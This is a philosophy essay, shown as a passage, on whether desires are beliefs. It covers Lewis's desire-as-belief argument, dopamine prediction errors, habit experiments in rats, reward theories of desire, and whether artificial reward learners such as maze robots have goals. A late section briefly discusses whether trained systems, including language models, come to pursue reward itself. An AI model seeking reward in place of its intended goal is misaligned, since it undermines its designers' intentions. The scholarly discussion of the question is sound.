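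Lewis had anticipated this and called it "too easy". Whatever number measures her desire, she probably has that credence in *some* proposition, but we have no reason to say that it is the proposition that the bypass is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that the dispute was about whether beliefs are necessarily connected with desires, not about objective goodness. They admit that subjectivism makes it hard to see how people disagree, since two residents who each report their own attitude can both be correct. Their best example is therefore the word "right". Many consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best expected results by the agent's own credences. What is right for a doctor to prescribe would then change as she learns more, even if what is good does not.

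This gets around the proof, but it does not make the thesis true. A doctor who knows what she believes and values will be almost certain which of two drugs has the better expected results, given those beliefs and values. Her credence that it is right to prescribe that drug will be nearly 1, and her credence for the other will be nearly 0. But if the drugs' expected results are close, her desires to prescribe them should be almost equally strong.

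Byrne and Hájek suggest another escape in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), which is to adopt a version of causal decision theory. Causal decision theorists value an act by what it would bring about, not by what is likely given that someone performs it. One way to calculate this value is to take each possibility in which the council does not build the bypass and ask how things would have gone if it had. After the planner's remark, the resident has credence 1/3 in each of three possibilities. Building the bypass is good in one and would have been good in another, so its causal value is 2/3, which equals the resident's credence that it is good.

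Lewis was a causal decision theorist about which acts to choose. As Hájek and Pettit explain, he used Jeffrey's theory here because he wanted to measure how desirable a state of affairs is, and winning a million dollars is desirable whether or not anyone can bring it about. That is a fair reason if the question is what a person would be glad to hear. But the Humean theory of motivation is about what gets people to act, and the causal measure seems at least as suitable for that. However, using the causal measure to escape Lewis's refutation works only on some formulations of causal decision theory, and *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives a counterexample to both causal and evidential versions of the simple thesis. Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the refutation may apply only to "hyper-idealised" agents, or that decision theory may be unable to express what anti-Humeans mean.

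Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, note that the planner's remark mixes two subjects, what the council will do and what is good. They treat a possible world as a pair of all the non-evaluative facts and all the evaluative ones. If a person's credences about the two are independent, learning purely non-evaluative facts never changes her purely evaluative beliefs. Within these limits, the thesis is consistent with the claim that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged.

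The thesis holds only within narrow limits. If the resident finds out that the bypass would go through an ancient wood, she should become less confident that it would be good, although she has learnt only a non-evaluative fact. Whether the bypass is good is therefore not a *purely* evaluative question. Bradley and List accept that the least objectionable version of the thesis covers only complete descriptions of the non-evaluative facts, but most things people want are far less specific.

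For cases like the planner's remark, Bradley and List recommend giving up the claim that learning A cannot change how desirable A is. If news that building has started would be evidence about whether the bypass is good, we should expect the resident to change her evaluation when she hears it. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* agrees that the claim is false, and adds that it conflicts with Jeffrey's own theory. Jeffrey's desirability measures how welcome some news would be, and something a person is already certain of is no longer news to her. But this conflict seems to be mostly about where we put zero on the scale. A prize-winner who knows she has won can no longer hope to win, but she may still prefer winning to losing as strongly as before. Rejecting the claim also doesn't save the simple thesis, because *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* refutes every version with only two levels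 of goodness without relying on the claim.

### What the theorem leaves standing

Two levels of goodness are too few. Suppose a man is certain that a biscuit would be good and 60 per cent confident that a new job would be. According to the simple thesis, he should want the biscuit more, even if he thinks the job, if good, would be wonderful. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) recommends replacing the credence that something is good with its *expected* goodness, so that the job can count for more. Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this, and that it is consistent with decision theory.

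Humeans can accept the equation of desire with expected goodness because it is a claim about what rationality requires. It doesn't describe most actual people, since few want things exactly as much as they expect them to be good, and this is clear without a theorem. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* points out that Smith allows that rationality can require certain desires of people with certain beliefs, as it does in his own theory of normative reasons. So the equation could hold for all rational people even if each of them had a belief and a separate desire. If no such equation holds, some looser connection between the two could still be necessary.

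Lewis refuted the claim that every rational person's desire for a thing, as Jeffrey measures it, equals her credence in one fixed proposition about whether it is good. This does not show that no desire is a belief, because the strength of a desire might depend on something other than confidence. Graham Oddie thought that Lewis's result, if sound, would come about as close as any argument could to refuting realism about value, but that seems much too strong.

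### Desires as beliefs about reasons

In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory leaves Lewis's objection aside and defends the view that wanting to do something just is believing that one has a normative reason to do it. Since reasons can be weak or strong, he can say that a person wants something more when she believes she has a stronger reason for it, however confident she is in that belief. The reason need not be moral, since someone may believe she has reason to read a novel because it will be fun.

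On this view, moral judgements can be beliefs and can move people, even if only desires can move people. These three claims look inconsistent only if we assume that no desire is a belief. Gregory also thinks his view explains why desires respond to evidence. Someone who is asked whether she wants a spare plane ticket to China will think about the sights, the food and the weather, much as she would if asked whether there was any reason to go. And if someone persuades her that there is no reason to vote for a party, she may rationally stop wanting to vote for it.

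Gregory deals with direction of fit by giving a desire two contents, as defenders of besires do. Hunger looks like a more obvious counterexample, because people get hungry whatever they believe. Gregory separates the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat. People want dessert when they are no longer hungry, and someone on a religious fast may be hungry without wanting to eat. Usually, hungry people take their hunger as a reason to eat, and so they want to. Butlin's claim that hunger is a drive and not a desire would fit Gregory's view well.

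Weakness of will seems to show that people can believe they have a reason to do something without wanting to do it. Gregory describes Sally, who knows that she has very good reasons to give up smoking but carries on. He replies that she does want to stop, since it would be incredible for her to say, if asked, that she preferred to smoke. She lacks motivation, because desires can motivate people but don't always do so, just as beer can make people drunk but doesn't always. Smith took people with depression to have kept their moral beliefs and lost their desires, whereas Gregory thinks they have kept both but lack motivation.

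Addiction raises the opposite problem. Amy craves heroin but believes she has very little reason to take it. Gregory suggests that she has a weak desire that motivates her much more than it should, that a compulsion moves her instead, or that both do. These are all possible, but if a desire can motivate people far too little or far too much, and a compulsion can move them without any desire, then hardly anything people do could count against the theory. Humeans face a similar complaint, but Smith's dispositional account at least gives them a test for hidden desires. Gregory has to rely more on what people say they prefer and how they respond to reasons.

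Stocker's perverse agent, who does something *because* he thinks there is reason not to, is also awkward for Gregory. Gregory says that Satan takes the badness of an act as a reason to do it. The perverse agent would similarly have to take the reasons against an act as reasons for it, but Stocker doesn't describe him that way. Animals are another awkward case. Gregory could allow that a cat has a minimal grasp of reasons, as it has of milk, or he could say that cats have drives and not desires. The second option would require him to give up Smith's claim that the hungry cat at the door and the person sending money both act on desires.

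Some philosophers prefer the view that to want something is for it to *seem* good, which would allow a person to crave what she believes is worthless. Gregory replies with an example. Trailers make one film look thrilling and another dull, but critics and friends have told him that the thrilling one is terrible and the dull one excellent. He wants to see the one that looks dull. His desire follows his beliefs rather than the appearances, and he thinks that desires generally respond to advice and deliberation in a way that appearances do not.

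### Desires as representing what ought to be

Gregory and Smith agree that desires have the power to motivate. In the *Introduction* to the collection that includes Gregory's chapter, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call the view that desires are essentially motivational states the main "dogma" about desire, because philosophers so often assume it without defending it. In the same collection, Lauria (2017) argues in *The 'Guise of the Ought-to-Be'* that to want something is to represent it as what ought to be.

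On Lauria's view, someone who wants hungry people to be fed represents their being fed, and the "ought" lies in how she represents it. This differs from believing that they ought to be fed, where the "ought" is part of what she represents as a fact. Lauria means the kind of "ought" found in "Cancer ought not to exist", which does not give anyone a reason to act.

The difference from Gregory matters for desires that have little to do with action. Gregory analyses only desires to *do* things, and assumes that he could treat a desire for rain as a desire to bring rain about. Lauria points out that rain satisfies a desire for rain, whatever causes it. If Romeo means to write to Juliet to arrange a meeting but runs into her first, he has got what he wanted, and it doesn't matter that he never wrote.

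Lauria also argues against identifying desires with evaluations of any kind. A man who suddenly wants a paper plane can explain this by saying that he finds paper planes beautiful. If wanting one were the same as evaluating it favourably, he would only be saying that he wants one because he wants one. Gregory can reply that the belief that paper planes are beautiful explains a different belief, that there is reason to get one. A better objection is that a person looking at Niagara Falls may still think it good to see the falls, but it would be odd for her to say that she *wants* to see them. Lauria thinks that norms also lapse once they are satisfied, as when someone who ought to answer a question has answered it. The happily married man from earlier, who still wants to be married to his wife, looks like an exception, but Lauria can allow for him because some norms, like the norm that we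 should respect one another, also continue while people satisfy them.

It is less clear that Lauria has explained direction of fit. He says that the world should conform to our desires because it should conform to norms, but this is open to Frost's objection that the world is not an agent and cannot conform to anything. His account also resembles Velleman's and may presuppose an understanding of desire in the same way. Someone who craves a cigarette and is disgusted with herself does not obviously represent her smoking as how things should be.

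If Lauria is right, Smith can still distinguish believing that people ought to be fed from wanting them to be fed, but he must give up his view that a desire is a disposition to act. Lauria imagines that depression has destroyed all of Romeo's dispositions to act, though Romeo still wants Juliet to be well. His desire would then be what normally gives him a disposition to act, not the disposition itself. Lauria also holds that desires depend on evaluations, so Ruth could have come to want people to be fed because she thought it would be good. Nagel could accept that explanation of Ruth's gift because it allows her desire to arise from her belief.

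## Reward learning in animals and the nature of desire

If a desire is the state that underlies a disposition to act, as Lauria thinks, we can ask what that state is. Some philosophers think the answer has to come from science, much as chemists discovered what water is. Timothy Schroeder looked for whatever in the brain produces the actions, feelings and thoughts we associate with desire, and concluded that it is the system that lets animals learn from reward. To assess his theory and its rivals, we need to know how this learning works.

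### Reward, value and prediction error

In learning theory, a reward is a signal that strengthens the behaviour that preceded it. A drop of juice can produce this signal in a thirsty monkey. Mathematical models treat a reward as a number and a punishment as a negative number. The number depends on the animal's state as well as the juice, since a monkey that has just drunk its fill may get little or no reward from more.

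Most of what an animal does brings reward later, if at all. Models therefore also include a value function, which gives each situation a *value*, an estimate of how much reward will follow it. Some models assign values to actions too. Something can have a high value without being rewarding in itself. Haas's *Reinforcement learning* gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which is worth doing only because it leads to a cup of coffee.

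The animal has to learn these values from experience. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the best-known method, temporal-difference learning, in the 1980s. At each step, the learner calculates a prediction error:

prediction error = reward + (discount × value of the next situation) − value of the current situation

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner multiplies the error by another number, the learning rate, and adds the result to the value of the current situation. The value rises if things have gone better than predicted and falls if they have gone worse.

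Suppose that a light comes on before a drop of juice in each of three trials. The juice is worth 1, nothing of value follows it, the light starts with a value of 0, and the learning rate is 1/2. On the fourth trial, the experimenter withholds the juice.

| Trial | Light's value before | Reward | Prediction error | Light's value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
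| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | about 0.44 |

The value rises by less each time because the juice is less of a surprise. A single disappointment then halves it.

The equation includes the value of the next situation so that the learner does not have to wait for the final outcome. Haas borrows an example from Sutton. If a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday lowers this to 60 per cent, she can already conclude that Monday's figure was too high. Similarly, if the light has a value of 0.875 and a buzzer sounds before it, the buzzer gains some value as soon as the light comes on, before any juice arrives.

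This way of learning explains a result called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, the experimenter adds a sound to the light. Food always follows the light and sound together, but the rat doesn't learn that the sound predicts food. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

### Dopamine neurons

Recordings from monkeys suggested that something very like this error occurs in the brain. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, described recordings from single neurons in the midbrain that release the chemical messenger dopamine. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a light came on, and then received juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice.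 If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate exactly when the juice was due.

These results match the equation. At first the monkey does not expect the juice, so the error is positive. Once the light fully predicts the juice, the juice produces no error. The light still comes without warning and raises the expected reward from zero, so the positive error now occurs at the light. If the juice fails to come, the error is negative. Schultz and colleagues reported that 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

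A match like this does not show that dopamine *causes* learning, but later experiments gave better evidence for that claim. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a blocking experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues artificially stimulated rats' dopamine neurons. The rats then learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. Inhibiting the neurons has the opposite effect, as if an outcome had been worse than predicted.

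Dudhabhate and Costa count the original finding among the most replicated in neuroscience, but they expect neuroscientists either to revise the theory significantly or to abandon it. Many dopamine neurons do not follow the pattern. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine also rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, though a small change to the model can accommodate this. It is harder to explain why dopamine should affect learning when there is no reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) argues that dopamine is critical to learning about unrewarding events. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) propose that some dopamine signals concern errors in predicting actions.

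How fast animals learn poses another challenge to the standard model. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a tone, with either one minute or ten minutes between trials. The one-minute group began to lick in anticipation after 94 trials on average and the ten-minute group after about nine, so both needed roughly the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the ten-minute group. The standard model can fit these results if that group is given a learning rate ten times as high, but it does not predict the difference.

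Burke and colleagues favour a model on which animals learn by looking back. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* explains that when a reward arrives, the animal searches for what came before it. The model is still disputed. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced extra rewards weakened what animals had learned about a cue more than extra rewards that followed another cue did, and they took this to support forward-looking predictions. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the animals may have generalised from one cue to the other, which would have protected what they had learned.

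This uncertainty matters to anyone who identifies desire with something dopamine neurons do. But the distinction between reward and the prediction of reward doesn't depend on what dopamine does, and experiments that measure only behaviour suggest that animals use predictions in more than one way.

### Pressing a lever for food, or from habit

A rat could decide whether to press a lever by using a model of its surroundings. The model represents pressing as a way to get food, and the rat combines this with how much it currently values the food. Haas compares this model-based control to a chess player's search through possible moves. Under model-free control, the rat stores a value for pressing, based on how past presses turned out, and presses if that value is high enough. This takes less computation, but the stored value contains no information about what the reward was.

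Psychologists try to tell habitual from goal-directed behavior by making a food reward less attractive. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering the main effect. Rats learn to press a lever for food, some with moderate training and some with much more. The experimenter then devalues the food for half of them, either by letting them eat their fill or by making them ill after they eat it. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* explains that the other half go through the same procedure with a different food. Finally, all the rats can press the lever, but no food comes.

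After moderate training, rats that no longer want the food press less than the others, but after extensive training, devaluing the food makes little difference. Experimenters must withhold the food during the test, because a rat that received unpleasant food for pressing could learn to press less by trial and error. The test shows whether the rat can combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings the food and that the food is now bad.

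A stored value would fail this test. Suppose, using the numbers from the monkey example, that pressing has a stored value of 0.875 when the rat is poisoned in another cage. The food is now worth −1 to the rat, but the stored value is still 0.875 because no press has led to an error. A rat using a model would predict a bad outcome at once. Both groups will press less as the test goes on because no food comes, so the experimenter needs rats with undevalued food for comparison.

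Experiments continue to give evidence of both kinds of control. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned by pressing than after drinking another flavour. This sensitivity to devaluation depends on more than the amount of training. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes rats that were sensitive after one session but could soon lose this sensitivity when the appearance of the lever started each trial. By contrast, in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less after drinking it freely.

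Researchers have had difficulty producing habits in people this way, and de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that positive results can also mislead, because if a procedure doesn't make people want the outcome less, they may appear to act from habit while still pursuing it as a goal.

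Model-based and model-free control also do not divide neatly between brain systems, so the distinction is clearer when drawn between ways of choosing. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that rats' dopamine neurons responded to cues that had never preceded a reward, if the rats could infer that the cues had value.

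### Which states are beliefs and which are desires?

A rat that uses a model seems to have both states that the Humean theory requires. It represents pressing the lever as a way to get food, which is a means–end belief that it should give up if the experimenter disconnects the lever. It also values the food, which gives it a goal. It should keep this goal when there is no food, and try another way to get food if it learns of one. The experimenter can also change each state separately, by poisoning the food to change what the rat wants or disconnecting the lever to change what it believes.

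The division is imperfect, because the rat also has to learn how good the food is. Balleine's full rats kept pressing until they discovered that the food was less appealing on a full stomach. Their valuation of the food seems to have been out of date, and in this respect even a state that sets a goal can be open to correction.

A stored action value is harder to classify. When pressing stops producing food, the value falls, much as a belief that pressing produces food would weaken. But a high value also gets the rat to press, and under model-free control the rat doesn't need to consult anything else.

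Smith's dispositional account gives different results depending on what we take the value's content to be. If the content is *that pressing brings a lot of reward*, the value is like a belief, because it tends to fall when the rat finds otherwise and does not dispose the rat to make pressing more rewarding. If the content is *that the rat presses*, the value is like a desire, because it persists when the rat is not pressing and gets the rat to press. One state can coherently play both roles, just as the belief that adultery is wrong can dispose someone to be faithful.

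But the stored value is not a very good example of either a belief or a desire. A woman who hears that the bakery has closed stops believing that she can buy bread there, even if she hasn't tried the door. The stored value does not respond to such indirect evidence, and only what happens after a press can change it. It is also less flexible than a desire in Smith's sense, because it disposes the rat only to press, whatever the rat learns about other ways to get food.

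On the biological-function account, stored values plausibly have two functions: matching the reward that an action will bring and selecting actions. This would make them pushmi-pullyu representations, like the hen's food call. The account explains better than Smith's what has gone wrong with the overtrained rat. The value no longer matches what pressing will bring, but it still causes the rat to press. We can say this even if the value has no tendency to change until the rat presses again.

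A Humean need not treat the rat's habit as a counterexample. If the rat would press whether or not it wanted the food, it is not pressing *in order to* get food, and may have no motivating reason in Smith's sense. Haas describes simpler behaviour that is not even learned, such as chickens pecking hundreds of times at a feeder that gives them no seed. A Humean clearly does not have to explain each peck by a belief and a desire.

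Human habits are harder to set aside. Suppose a woman locks her front door as she leaves, out of habit but intentionally. Like someone who jumps for joy, she has a goal in the Humean's thin sense, so the Humean needs to show that she desires to lock the door and doesn't just have a stored value for doing so. He could say that she would look for another way to lock it if her key broke, but in that case she is probably not acting on a stored value alone.

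A Humean can also object that the word "reward" already presupposes a desire. The value of pressing is an estimate of how much reward it will bring, and one might think that food counts as a reward only because the rat wants it. Schroeder's theory develops this thought into an account of what desire is.

### Desire as treating something as a reward

Schroeder presented his theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They hold that to want a state of affairs P for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward". This means that representing P as being the case helps to produce the signal that drives the person's reward learning.

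Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. When his partner approaches, he steps back in time, she smiles, and the dance goes on smoothly. If her smile makes his brain release a positive learning signal, he will be more likely to step back that way again. On the reward theory, he therefore wants her to smile, or wants something that her smile indicates, such as her approval.

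The theory avoids some of the problems of identifying desires with dispositions to act. Quinn's man is disposed to turn on every radio he finds, but under this theory that disposition alone does not mean he wants to. Sue can want the 49ers to win even though she can do nothing to help them, because news of a win can still act as a reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire adds that the theory lets a desire stay equally strong while its effects vary. Someone who is tired or in a low mood may be less disposed to do things for a child without wanting the child's welfare any less.

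But the entry also describes a consequence that many people find hard to accept. A creature that could neither move nor feel, and so would neither pursue sunny days nor enjoy them, could still want them if its representations of them drove learning in the right way. A defender can reply that we discover what desire is by studying ordinary cases, just as we discover that water is H₂O. In human beings, reward signals normally affect movement and feeling. This reply is reasonable if one system underlies all the ordinary effects of desire, but recent work on dopamine makes that less certain.

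The theory would give the Humean a neat account of the rat's habit. The rat's desire consists in its brain treating food as a reward, while the stored value is a prediction. Arpaly and Schroeder say explicitly that a system that makes predictions cannot contain desires, because predictions are true or false. In Pober's account of their view, the brain's measure of *received* reward determines how much reward the animal is getting rather than representing it, so the measure cannot be mistaken.

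### Is desire a prediction of reward?

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder identify them with the wrong states. His main objection is that a desire gets a person to act before she has what she wants, but she receives the reward only once she has it. When the light gets a trained monkey to reach for the lever, the monkey has not yet received any juice, only predicted it. Pober concludes that to want something is for one's reward system to *expect* it to be rewarding.

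Arpaly and Schroeder describe standing desires, which people can have while asleep, so they need not say that received reward triggers each action. Pober answers that a standing desire must be able to become active when it is time to act, as a light bulb can be switched on. Arpaly and Schroeder could still say that the desire works indirectly. The monkey's brain treats juice as a reward, so the monkey has learned to expect reward after the light, and this expectation gets it to reach. This reply is a problem for a Humean because it implies that a prediction, rather than a desire, moves the monkey at that moment.

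Pober also gives two examples. Marge expects to hate frogs' legs, tries them to please her host and loves them. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it much too sweet. If desires depend on received reward, Marge seems to have wanted frogs' legs all along, and Homer seems not to have wanted his Milky Way. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that Marge wanted a certain taste without knowing that frogs' legs had it, and that Homer wanted a taste he wrongly thought the bar had. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer did want the bar and that Marge came to want frogs' legs only later. Pober seems right about the specific foods, but the examples do not show what either Marge or Homer wanted for its own sake.

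On Haas's alternative, a person wants something if her mind assigns it either reward or expected value, even if she is unaware of it. She can then want to grind the coffee beans as well as to drink the coffee, whereas the original reward theory covers only what people want for its own sake. But on this view the overtrained rat presumably still wants to press, though the food now disgusts it. Haas suggests that we may eventually do better to replace the ordinary notion of desire with those of reward and expected value. There would then be no single state for the Humean theory to be about.

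If desires are predictions, they can be false, which seems to conflict with their direction of fit. Pober responds with Bence Nanay's distinction between how a state represents the world and how we use the state. Someone may both believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and want it to be. Both states represent a sunny day, but if the morning is grey, she should give up the belief, and if she had a machine to control the weather, she should use it to satisfy the desire. Pober says that a desire could therefore have the content of a prediction, as long as we do not treat it like a predictive belief.

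However, these predictions resemble beliefs in one respect, because the reward system revises them in light of experience. After one bite, Homer's system lowers the reward it predicts from a Milky Way, and on Pober's theory his desire for one weakens. The direction of fit again depends on which content we consider. Homer's state does not go away merely because he has no Milky Way, but it weakens when he finds that having one is not rewarding. Desires on Pober's theory therefore resemble Gregory's beliefs about reasons. One difference is that Homer's reward system could predict reward from the bar even if he sincerely believed that he would not enjoy it.

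### Wanting without liking

The gap between expected and experienced reward is largest in addiction. On Pober's interpretation of the evidence, addictive drugs flood the brain with dopamine and so make the reward system predict more reward from the drug than it gives. Arpaly and Schroeder infer that an addict wants the drug less than her behaviour suggests, so she is less to blame for taking it than someone who behaved the same way because they wanted it more. Pober replies that if desires are expectations of reward, the inflated prediction makes her desire itself stronger, so this argument for excusing her fails, though there may be others.

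The evidence comes from Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who interpret it differently. They distinguish "wanting", the pull something exerts on an animal, from "liking", the pleasure the animal takes in it, and they connect dopamine with wanting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, rats without their dopamine reward systems can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs cause pleasure without acting through this system. These findings are evidence against Carolyn Morillo's view that episodes of pleasure *are* releases of dopamine and that desires are episodes of pleasure. They fit better with Schroeder's view that the reward system is one of the normal causes of pleasure.

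The separation of wanting from liking also supports Smith's claim that desires are not feelings, since something can move an animal or a person more strongly than we would expect from the pleasure it gives. But wanting in Berridge's sense may not be desire in Smith's. If the sight of a syringe pulls an addict towards it whatever she believes would get her the drug, her state is more like the rat's habit than the flexible disposition that Smith describes. Gregory's heroin addict, Amy, could be in such a state, and we cannot tell from the experiments alone whether to call it a desire or a compulsion.

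### Do desires represent value?

Peter Carruthers defends a theory on which desires are more like beliefs. In *Pleasure and Desire*, a post about his book *Explaining our Actions* (2025), he writes that to want something is to represent it with pleasure as part of the representation. When a person thinks of going for a swim, systems in her brain respond to the idea with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and this becomes part of how she represents the swim. Pleasure represents adaptive value, though the person need not think of it that way. A desire can therefore be correct or incorrect, and Carruthers concludes that it does not have world-to-mind direction of fit.

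On his view, people form an intention by weighing the values their desires represent, together with their beliefs about means and likelihoods. It is the intention that the world has to fit. Desires also include an automatic urge to act, which does have world-to-mind direction of fit, but he thinks the urge influences decisions only indirectly, because resisting it can be unpleasant.

The argument seems to move too quickly from the claim that desires can be incorrect to a conclusion about their direction of fit. Suppose Ruth's desire that people in the famine be fed represents their being fed as valuable. The desire is incorrect if their being fed would not be valuable, but not merely because they are still hungry. While they are hungry, she still wants them to be fed, and their hunger helps explain why she forms an intention to send money. So her desire can be incorrect about value and still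 have a world-to-mind direction of fit with respect to their being fed. Carruthers could answer that only the intention is directed at changing the world, but that depends on his account of decision-making and does not follow from the claim that desires can be incorrect.

It is also doubtful that *adaptive* value is the right standard of correctness. Perhaps feeding strangers does not help Ruth or her descendants survive. Learning this would give her no reason to think her desire was mistaken, whereas learning that a belief was false would give her a reason to give it up. Carruthers's standard might be a way to determine when the systems that produce pleasure are doing what they evolved to do, but people assess their own desires by other considerations.

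Berridge's evidence raises a further difficulty, because an addict may want a drug much more than she likes it. Carruthers could reply that her anticipation greatly exaggerates how much she will enjoy the drug. He distinguishes the pleasure of anticipating something from the pleasure of having it, and allows that pleasure can be unconscious, as when signals about sugar and fat travel from the gut to the brain. The automatic urge might also explain some of her behaviour.

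If Carruthers is right, Smith's third premise is false as it stands, since the world must fit intentions, not desires. A Humean could still hold that nobody forms an intention without a desire. On this theory, a desire involves a representation of an outcome and a degree of pleasure or displeasure. Carruthers denies that desires are attitudes to propositions, so they are not ordinary beliefs even though they can be incorrect. Ruth's belief that she ought to help might lead her to take some pleasure in the idea of helping, perhaps without noticing it, but the belief alone would not be a desire.

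## Do artificial reward learners have beliefs and desires?

It is hard to say which states of an animal's brain are its desires, partly because neuroscientists have to infer what each state does. Engineers who build an artificial reward learner often write its main parts as separate pieces of code, so they can change one without changing the others. If a small robot has learned to find cheese in a maze, for example, we can ask whether each of its parts is a state that the world must fit.

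### The parts of a reward learner

The robot's reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what happens, such as 1 when the robot reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise. Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, distinguishes two roles for such a function in the standard theory. It defines the best behaviour as whatever brings in the most reward, and it describes the feedback the learner receives. In the first role it does look like something the world must fit, but the standard belongs to the engineers, who, as Haas explains, design the reward to communicate what they want the artificial agent to achieve. In the second role it is not part of the robot either, because the robot receives its rewards from outside.

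A goal can be someone's own even if another person set it. Anscombe's shopper may have got his list from his wife, but he carries it with him and looks at it as he shops. Most artificial learners, however, cannot consult their reward function, and engineers usually stop calculating rewards when training ends. A robot trained to find cheese still finds it after that. If the reward function were the robot's desire, the robot would lose that desire when training ended, even though its behaviour stayed the same.

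By contrast, Haas cites a puzzle from Juechems and Summerfield, who point out that nobody awards an animal points, as a video game does for shooting monsters. The taste of an apple is just another observation, and the animal itself has to work out how rewarding it is. This is why Schroeder could look for desires in the reward system. Surprisingly, his theory implies that the trained robot would not want cheese for its own sake, however resourcefully it looked for some, because a program outside the robot assigns the rewards during training and nothing assigns them afterwards.

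If the robot has a world model, the model is the easiest part to classify. It predicts what will follow each move, and the learning algorithm corrects it when a prediction fails, so it resembles a belief. The value function is mixed in the same way as the rat's stored values, and some training methods use it only to guide learning, so engineers discard it afterward. The policy is the rule that determines the next move from what the robot senses. It gets the robot to move but need not contain anything about the results of those moves.

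Some systems also receive a goal as an input, such as the position of a room that a robot must reach. This input is the part of the system most like the shopper's list. It stays the same when the robot is not in that room, it leads to different moves from different starting points, and an engineer can change it without changing the world model. But whether the robot has a goal depends on how the rest of the system uses the input. If the robot has stored one move for every combination of target room and current position, the input only selects a row in a table of moves.

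### Why reward need not be the goal

*Two notions of a goal* discusses Alex Turner's argument that trained systems do not generally pursue reward, though people often assume that a reward learner must want it. If the robot found the cheese by detecting something yellow and moving towards it, reward strengthens both processes. Nothing in the robot has to represent reward, just as a rat can learn to press a lever without knowing about dopamine.

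*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric, which guides learning, from a target state, which the agent acts to bring about. People keep learning as they act, whereas a system whose training has ended acts without learning further.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains the difference with a fable about a demon that edits an agent's desires. If the agent desires something to degree 10, and getting it brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon does not understand what the desires are about, so it adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking of. The essay adds that the first thing to predict a reward tends to keep the credit for it. For example, a child learns that eating candy is rewarding, and later that it produces certain signals in her brain. She does not come to crave the signals, because candy already predicts the reward,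 as the light did in the blocking experiment. However, the essay allows that a learner who is thinking about reward when a reward arrives may also acquire some desire for reward itself.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from a writer known as gwern, who holds that a broad range of learning algorithms pursue reward. This seems right about a planner that can consult the reward function directly and search for the highest-scoring course of action. Whether other systems pursue reward depends on what training happened to strengthen. Language models are an important case because they are trained on text about reward before they are trained with it, so they could already have a tendency to seek reward that the later training strengthens.

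Turner's argument leaves open that a trained system has a goal. Training may have instilled one that coincided with reward, such as reaching cheese, yellow things or the room on the left. If the cheese was always yellow and on the left, these goals would have earned the same reward, so we cannot tell from the training record which of them the robot has and have to change the maze to find out.

### Two robots in one maze

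Suppose the maze has a single fork. The left turn leads to room A and the right turn to room B, and during training the cheese was always in A. One robot, the table robot, uses model-free control. It has stored a value of 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, and it takes the turn with the higher value. The other, the planner, has a map of where each turn leads and where the cheese is. It assigns a value of 1 to reaching cheese and compares routes before moving. If nothing has changed since training, both robots turn left.

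One night we move the cheese to B. In the morning both robots turn left, since neither has any information about the move. The planner has made the same kind of mistake Ruth made when she sent money to a closed account. When it finds A empty, it corrects its map, and if the map also records that one of the rooms always contains cheese, it will turn right on the next run. The table robot lowers the value of turning left. With a learning rate of 1/2, the value falls to 0.5, then 0.25, but never reaches 0, so the robot will keep turning left unless it sometimes tries the other turn at random.

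Now suppose both robots see the cheese in B before they set off. The planner records on its map that the cheese is in B and turns right, although it has never been rewarded for turning right. The table robot's values depend only on where it is, so it turns left.

Finally, we could leave the cheese in A and change the reward function so that the robots are rewarded for reaching B instead. Before they relearn anything, both robots turn left. The planner does so because the cheese is still in A.

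| Change before the next run | Table robot | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| The cheese moves to B, out of sight | Turns left | Turns left |
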